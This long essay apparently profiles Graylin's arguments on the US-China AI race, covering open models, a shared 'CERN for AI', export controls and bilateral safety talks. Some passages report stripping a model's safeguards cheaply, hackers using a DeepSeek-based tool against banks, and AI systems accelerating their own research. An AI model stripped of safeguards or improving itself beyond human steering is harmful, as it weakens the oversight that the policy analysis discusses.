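The letter was part of an investigation by two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. In their joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, they compare Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion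 programme to replace it. The chairmen think the Chinese models will be a worse problem, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

Their evidence on dependence is mixed. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that versions of Qwen help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day, and that the delivery company DoorDash expected replacing one Chinese model to take six months. But both companies told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that using US servers greatly reduces the risk of user data reaching China. Huawei's customers, by contrast, relied on the manufacturer for parts and updates. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, though it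 may not get the next one.

The chairmen also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities, and that state money lets them sell at a loss. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly describes open-weight models as a product of Chinese industrial policy. This is compatible with Graylin's story about DeepSeek, since a government can adopt a strategy it didn't invent, but it makes the strategy look less generous.

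The chairmen's most serious argument concerns hacking, which Graylin himself considers the greatest danger. In September 2026 an American laboratory found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen say removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. Whoever attacked several South Korean banks that autumn reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Graylin has not explained how to reconcile his warnings about misuse with his support for open models.

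Graylin and the chairmen partly agree on the remedy. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work among the chairmen's 12 recommendations. Graylin had told Zomorodi that the United States should probably be releasing open models as well.

### A CERN for AI

Graylin sees a shared laboratory, a "CERN for AI", as the way to the Star Trek future. CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries pay for machines that none would build alone, and publish what they find. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a CERN for AI as a single civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies. In Graylin's version, governments and companies would first link their existing data centres and train large models on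 them together. They would also create a global data pool containing every country's languages, science, history and culture. Anyone could use the results.

By 2026 he was also presenting a shared laboratory as a way to save money. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that about a hundred laboratories were building nearly the same thing, with models that differed by only 2 to 4 percent. He said this duplication made demand for chips, energy and water a hundred times what was necessary. He argued that the existing data centres would be enough for one very capable model, which companies could then adapt for medicine or business and sell.

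Laboratories do duplicate work, but merging them would save far less than a hundredfold, because a few companies do most of the spending. If five laboratories of equal size did all of it, merging them would cut the training bill to a fifth. It wouldn't cut the cost of answering users' questions, and answering them takes a large share of the world's AI chips. Competing laboratories also try different methods. Graylin admires the cheap techniques that DeepSeek developed, and a single world laboratory might never have tried them.

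Existing data centres are hard to link for training because they must exchange so much data. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on part of the data, and all the groups combine their corrections to the model before taking the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is two terabytes. Sending it over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds, and training requires many thousands of steps. Researchers can reduce the traffic by letting each site take many steps alone before combining the results. Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents this way in 2024, but leading models are far larger. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, a proposal for Europe, calls for about 200,000 new top-end Nvidia superchips on no more than five campuses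 with very fast connections between them.

The precedents he cites show that countries can cooperate, but none fits well:

| Precedent | What it shows | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Countries can share an expensive laboratory and its results; the World Wide Web began there | Its convention rules out military work, and particle physics offers no quick profit |
| International Space Station | The United States and Russia worked together after the Cold War | China has never taken part, and US law has restricted NASA's dealings with it since 2011 |
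| Montreal Protocol | Nearly every country agreed to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | It limits a harmful product, for which industry could find substitutes, and builds nothing |
| ITER, a fusion reactor in France | China and the United States are both members | Its planned start has slipped from 2016 to 2034 |

ITER is the closest match, since it includes both rivals and concerns a technology with great economic value. It also shows the risk of delay. If a shared AI laboratory ran even two years late, private companies would overtake it before it finished its first model.

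The proposal also raises the question of who would run the laboratory. If it gathered the world's best researchers and computers, it would hold the concentrated power that Graylin fears in private hands. Publishing everything it made would spread that power, but would also give each new model to hackers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in the same volume as Graylin, doubts that any one structure can be secure, fair, efficient and legitimate at once. According to Greenwood (2025), in *The Digitalist Papers*, an AI-assisted summary of the volume, Bostrom would let private companies build the technology and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Rivals would then own part of what they might otherwise want to sabotage. This plan would share the technology itself less than a joint laboratory would, but it could start with existing companies.

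### National models and displaced workers

Graylin opposes "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country builds for itself. His reason, which he discussed with Zomorodi in the TED conversation, is that a model trained on one nation's data will be more biased than one trained on everybody's. This is true of a model trained only on national sources, but few governments want that. Singapore, for instance, adapts foreign open models to the languages of South-East Asia. Governments mostly want control, so that no foreign company or state can cut them off. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership among "bridge powers", countries outside the two AI giants, and lists sovereignty among the benefits. It cites CERN as a precedent too, along with the aircraft maker Airbus. Graylin's global model would leave these countries dependent on an institution in which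 Washington and Beijing had the most computers and probably the most say.

For people who lose their jobs, he proposed a new GI Bill. The original, passed in 1944, paid for veterans' education and backed their home and business loans, and about eight million of them used it to study or train. Graylin wants something on that scale because earlier industrial revolutions took 40 to 80 years, he said, and this one will take five to ten. This proposal is more concrete than the virtual economy he described on his book tour. But the veterans came home to a boom in which employers needed them. Training helps a displaced worker only if there is a job that AI won't soon do equally well, and Graylin expects fewer of those. "Beyond Rivalry" goes further, adding a "universal basic income for innovation" to the retraining.

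### Whether the two governments would agree

Ruwitch said he was glad Graylin was making the case, and could imagine a small academic committee growing into something official. But he thought Graylin sounded like a product of Silicon Valley, where people are good at pitching audacious ideas. He couldn't see what would bring the two governments to cooperate, or even to talk about it, "without a crisis or a near crisis".

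He also gave a less flattering explanation of Chinese openness. China has less computing power than the United States, he said, and an underdog gains technical help and friends abroad by cooperating. He did not think China would share if it were ahead. There are already signs that he was right. Graylin said in 2026 that ByteDance, Tencent and, in part, Alibaba had closed some or all of their models, and the House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

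"Beyond Rivalry" addresses some of this by proposing less than full partnership. Greenwood's summary describes two tracks: the countries would keep competing in business and defence, and would cooperate on safety, technical standards, energy and open science. They would build trust through tit-for-tat, with each side matching the other's last move.

Tit-for-tat works only if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each country earns 3 points a round while both hold back. A country that breaks the agreement earns 5 that round, but both earn 1 in every later round. Breaking it gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round. If there is a 90 percent chance of another round each time, the expected loss is 18 points, so holding back is clearly better. If the chance is only 40 percent, because one side may soon build AGI and end the game, the expected loss is about 1.3 points,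 which is less than the gain, so breaking the agreement is better. Four researchers, among them Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, similarly conclude in the same volume that cooperation is stable when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but fragile when it seems near or the prize for being first looks large. This is a problem for Graylin, who at the start of 2025 thought AGI very likely within one to five years. His case for cooperation depends heavily on persuading both governments that there is no great prize for coming first.

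In May 2026, the month after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed safety guardrails for AI in Beijing. The announcement might count as Ruwitch's near crisis, but it led to talk of guardrails, not of a shared laboratory. The two countries could still trade safety techniques without sharing data centres. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a test for such exchanges: if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to have it.

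## 2026: why he says the United States has misread the race

Graylin spent much of 2026 trying to convince American audiences that the first country to build AGI will not win a great prize. He argued this in a paper for the Asia Society on 1 May, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and then in the Council on Foreign Relations interview with James Lindsay. That interview probably took place in late June or July, because he spoke of EU rules due in August as still to come. On 28 July the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026) paired him with Lindsay Gorman, a former White House adviser on technology and national security. Their event, *The Global AI Race*, covered who was ahead and whether the rivalry left room for cooperation. Grace Shao's *Virtual Fireside*, a written exchange for her newsletter AI Proem, followed some weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States on 24 September.

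### The case against a decisive advantage

Lindsay remarked that nobody won the electricity race. Graylin agreed, and disputed the argument for racing because he doubts that AGI would quickly improve itself into a system that could dominate the world. A system with "a million IQ", he said, would still know little of the world if it sat in a room watching game shows. However clever the experimenter, new knowledge comes from trying things out, which takes time, tools and access to data.

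This argument is good for medicine or manufacturing, where someone has to run the trial or build the factory. It is weaker for AI research, where most experiments are programs run on computers the laboratory already owns. Chips and the length of training runs still limit the pace, but a system could get much better at designing AI long before it got much better at curing cancer. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his ByteCast forecast that superintelligence might follow AGI within months, which most people would call a fast take-off.

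Since the summer, evidence from the laboratories has counted against his view, though not conclusively. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of its code changes, according to "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026). But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

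A doubling matters if it lasts, even though it is far from an overnight explosion. If one laboratory leads another by three months and then doubles its pace while its rival does not, after a year it is 15 months ahead, measured in work at the old pace. The lead stays short only if the rival also speeds up or can copy what the leader finds. Graylin expects copying, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

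His paper adds a stronger argument, about military use. Armed forces can't use a new model immediately. Graylin says the Pentagon takes more than 12 months to certify a model for secret work, and cites reports that planners of the 2026 operations against Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. To benefit from a lead of a few weeks, a government would have to launch an all-out attack with an untested system and then survive the retaliation. Believers in a decisive advantage can reply that a government in a hurry would waive the certification, and that a superintelligence might find a way to prevent retaliation. Nobody can rule that out, but a president would have to rely on the system's own assessment that retaliation could be prevented.

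### What ten times the computing power buys

Graylin also thinks Washington overrates computing power. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that ten times as much might halve a model's error rate, while changing one line of code could bring a five- or tenfold benefit. His claim about computing power is a rough version of a scaling law, a measured pattern in which error falls as computing power, data and model size grow.

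If error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is computing power, halving the error with each tenfold increase in C requires 10^(−α) = ½, or α of about 0.30. A model that gets 20 percent of questions wrong would get 10 percent wrong with ten times the computing power and 5 percent wrong with a hundred times. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, found an exponent of only about 0.05, which means a tenfold increase cuts the measured quantity by 11 percent.

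The two figures don't contradict each other, because Kaplan and colleagues measured loss rather than error rate. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.78, or 11 percent, raises the typical probability from about 13.5 to 17 percent. Small gains in reliability add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes a 50-step task 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 61 percent of the time. No fixed rule converts loss into error rate, so Graylin's claim of a halving may be about right on one test and badly wrong on another.

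He is right that better methods have mattered enormously. In "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's records to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, so something other than size is probably responsible, as Graylin said. But OpenAI made these gains in private, and if AI helped find them, they are also evidence for the self-improvement he doubts.

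Chips still matter as methods improve. A laboratory with a clever algorithm and ten times the computing power benefits from both, and it needs computing power to find the algorithm in the first place. Shao constantly hears about this from Chinese laboratories, which have to ration their experiments.

### A different race

Graylin says China isn't running towards AGI at all. Its AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims to put good-enough AI into most of the economy. He told Lindsay that the targets were 70 percent of industry in four or five years and 90 percent in nine or ten, but the plan's deadlines are much sooner. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), a record of a panel that January, gives them as 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and Graylin's own *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) gives the same dates. The percentages refer to the use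 of AI agents and smart devices, which is easier to achieve than rebuilding 90 percent of industry around AI.

Other specialists accept part of this. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) concludes that the race framework oversimplifies both countries' goals. Shao, who interviews the founders of Chinese laboratories, disagreed with the rest when Graylin asked whether those laboratories cared less about AGI. She thought that had been truer two years earlier. She wrote that the founders of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all serious about AGI, and that Alibaba now talks publicly about superintelligence. But she finds the Chinese laboratories more practical than American ones, partly because they have less money and fewer chips.

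The Chinese government may well be more interested in adoption, but Graylin's own reporting also suggests that China's leading laboratories are pursuing AGI, which he says only a minority of them want. After attending the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, with Triolo and colleagues, that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. His own definition of AGI is almost exactly the same.

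He supports the idea of two different races by comparing spending. He told Lindsay that the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year on AI, while China spends $50 billion to $80 billion and comes within 2 or 3 percent on all the benchmarks. In writing, he gives a lower American figure of over $800 billion, which is still at least ten times China's. But much of the American money buys data centres to serve customers, which would be needed even if American and Chinese models cost the same to train. Chinese laboratories also rent computing power abroad, which may not appear in counts of Chinese investment.

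A small gap in benchmark scores can also mislead, because a model that scores 94 percent fails twice as often as one that scores 97. But Graylin told Shao that the gap was large in government evaluations of cybersecurity, the field where he most fears misuse. The strongest Chinese open model scored roughly half as high as the leading American one.

Graylin uses the stag hunt, a model from game theory, to explain what he thinks the United States is doing wrong. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag feeds each of them for four weeks and a hare feeds one hunter for one week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so hunting the stag is the better choice only if he thinks the other is more than 25 percent likely to join in. The main obstacle is therefore mistrust, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a player does better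 by defecting even if the other cooperates. Graylin thinks the United States is chasing superintelligence, the stag, by itself while China collects hares. He wants both countries to collect hares first and pursue superintelligence together once they know how to make it safe.

But this comparison assumes what he needs to prove. A lone hunter goes hungry because, under the game's rules, one person can't catch a stag. The dispute is over whether one country can build superintelligence alone. If it can, and can keep the benefits, the American strategy makes sense again. Graylin also accepts that the military part of the competition, which worries Washington most, is a prisoner's dilemma.

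### Whether export controls helped China

Graylin told Lindsay that "every fence that we've erected" taught the Chinese to climb better. He was living in China when Washington restricted sales to Huawei and sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. He recalled that the next day, Chinese officials were calling his friends in the semiconductor business to offer money and help finding customers. Regulations later required data centres to buy some of their chips from domestic firms, which gave companies three to five years behind the leaders an income they had never had.

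His main example is DeepSeek, which he called as much a product of American policy as of Xi Jinping's. In his telling, Beijing restricted automated stock trading, which left the hedge fund High-Flyer with an idle cluster of a thousand GPUs. American visa policy kept top students in China, where DeepSeek could hire them. Chip controls then forced the company to invent cheaper methods.

The first part has the order wrong. High-Flyer had been building AI clusters for years and founded DeepSeek in July 2023, before the toughest trading restrictions arrived in 2024. The second part, Graylin's statement that nobody on the team had studied or worked in the United States, is exaggerated. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), found that more than half of the company's researchers had trained and worked only in China, but about a quarter had spent time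 at American institutions.

The third part is the most convincing. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and its engineers worked hard to get around that weakness. They also used a "mixture of experts", which runs only part of a large model on each token (37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters). American researchers had developed that technique years earlier, so the controls didn't lead to its invention, but they did make it more valuable to DeepSeek. Controls can also do damage even when they encourage ingenuity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

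Graylin's second example was a Chinese food-delivery company's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, which he said was trained entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips. He thought this changed the whole calculation about denying China chips. He also said the model was as large as Anthropic's Opus, although Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes. One such model shows that large-scale training on Huawei hardware is possible, but gives little indication of how much time and electricity it takes.

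Graylin's view of the chip controls after his trip to Shanghai was more careful than his Council on Foreign Relations interview would suggest. He and his colleagues report that people in the industry placed Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leaders. Chinese laboratories still trained their most advanced models largely on recent Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, up to 8,192 in its newest system. Graylin concluded that the controls "impose measurable costs", that nobody is cleanly getting around them at the frontier, and that tightening them further will achieve less and less.

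To show how the controls hurt Chinese companies, Shao pointed to Moonshot, which had to stop accepting new subscribers when Kimi K3 became popular because it was running out of chips. She thinks the controls slow China down now but give it more reason to build a separate industry later. Her view is a better summary than Graylin's line about fences, and it is close to what he writes in longer pieces.

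### The chips China declined and the chips it smuggled

In early 2026 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, and Beijing held up the purchases. Graylin estimated that the H200 was about twice as good as anything Huawei made. He argued that a country racing to AGI would have bought it, so China must care more about technological independence. In his May paper he cited remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none to China.

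The refusal is evidence about the government's priorities, but not about what the laboratories want. Shao says all of them would happily take more GPUs. The refusal also doesn't prove that Beijing has no interest in AGI, because a government that expected a long race and another supply cutoff by Washington might also accept a delay now to have its own chips later.

Smuggling complicates the picture. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from early December, estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips, five times the number in the Huawei cluster Graylin described. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to "3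 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony" (PBS News, December 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to smugglers.

On Future Lab Podcast's *The AI Power Game*, recorded shortly before the Beijing summit in May, Graylin said he was sure that many chips had reached China through the grey market. He left that out when he told Lindsay that China didn't want the H200. Buyers who break the law to get American chips plainly want them, even if their government would rather they bought from Huawei. This fits Graylin's complaint to Shao that Americans talk about "China" as if it were one actor, but it undermines his use of the H200 as proof of what China wants.

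Huang makes the same case against controls as Graylin does. *Jensen Huang Defends Nvidia Links and China Chip Policies Before Congress* (2026) summarises his prepared testimony, in which he warned that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. Beijing's refusal of the H200 also protects Huawei's home market whatever Washington does, so lifting the controls might not win the market back.

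Graylin doesn't want to abolish the controls. In his paper, he proposes limiting them to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and admits that in a war broader controls might give the United States more time. The Commerce Department has moved in the opposite direction, with a November rule on remote access to American AI technology. Depending on how officials enforce it, the rule could close off the foreign data centres that Graylin heard about in Shanghai.

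### Cooperation against hackers and terrorists

Graylin told Lindsay that governments have had weapons pointed at each other for decades and have mostly been afraid to use them, but that terrorists and some hackers have no such fear. He put the chance of an AI turning on humanity above zero but fairly low, and the chance of criminals and terrorists misusing AI at 100 percent. He thinks this gives the US and Chinese governments a reason to work together even if they distrust each other.

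He used to rely more on trade. He told Shao that he had expected commercial ties to keep relations stable, but that they had proved much weaker than he thought. He now puts more weight on shared dangers. His main proposals are:

- hotlines that both sides will answer, so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other government
- warnings to each other about weaknesses in banks and power grids
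- screening by the makers of biological and chemical synthesis equipment, most of which he says comes from the two countries
- a common way of testing for dangerous capabilities, and an agreed list of those that neither country will train

The hotline is the easiest of these proposals to agree on, but also the easiest to ignore. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Sharing weaknesses is harder, because intelligence agencies keep some for their own use, and a government that reports a weakness in its rival's power grid loses a way to break into it. Equipment screening requires less trust. It applies to a small number of manufacturers and helps regardless of which country's model a criminal has used.

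Graylin called safety cooperation a "no-brainer" because both countries want safer AI, but his Shanghai report shows that it is less simple. People close to Chinese regulators told him that "safety" there mostly means controlling information, and loss of human control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. He concluded that proposals about hackers and terrorists had a better chance. The Chinese side's most frequent request was for Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, so the United States may have to make concessions to get cooperation. His model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which American and Soviet negotiators concluded while expecting to remain enemies.

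The September summit produced something close to one item on his list. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which is odd if China isn't interested in it. Graylin had asked for an incident channel weeks before, but many others had also proposed one, and nothing suggests that he was responsible for the agreement.

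Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in "The AI arms race has a new front". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) noted in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." that no written statement from the talks included this. The two governments did not announce equipment screening or the sharing of weaknesses at either summit. The results support Graylin's belief that rivals can talk about AI, but so far the governments have agreed mainly on the parts that require the least from them.

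### The bubble

Graylin ended the Council on Foreign Relations interview by warning about the economics of AI. Building a gigawatt of data centres used to cost $10 billion to $12 billion, he said, but two or three years later it costs $45 billion to $50 billion, while the price of a token from a model of given ability falls by a factor of ten to forty each year. He called this combination "a recipe for economic disaster". He feared that a crash would bring unemployment and unrest, and make war and civil war more likely.

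This leaves out the number of tokens sold. Prices fall largely because better chips and more efficient models let the same data centre produce more. Suppose a centre sells 100 units of output at $1 each. If the price drops to 10 cents but the centre can now make and sell 1,000 units, it still takes in $100. A new centre that costs twice as much to build needs about $200 to do as well, so it must sell 2,000 units at that price or offer a better model at a higher one. An investor can't judge from falling prices alone whether that will happen.

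Judging by Graylin's own figures, demand seems to have kept up with falling prices so far. He told Shao that daily token use in China had grown a thousandfold in two years. That is about 32-fold a year, near the top of the range he gives for how fast prices are falling. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* he puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $44 billion in May 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025, though he attributes much of the rise to a passing frenzy.

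He does answer the point about demand in that essay, arguing that human attention and energy are limited and that energy use per person in rich countries eventually stopped rising even as efficiency improved. But AI agents can consume tokens without anyone reading them, so human attention may limit demand less than he supposes. Cisco is a better warning. It sold the equipment that ran the internet and was right about how important the internet would be, but it still lost more than 85 percent of its market value after March 2000, and its shares took until December 2025 to recover. AI investors, especially those who have borrowed to build, could likewise lose a great deal of money even while people use more AI every year.

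Graylin's view can be tested against his prediction that by 2032 most everyday AI queries will run on people's own devices or their employers' machines. If he is right, the owners of today's giant data centres will need to find other uses for them.
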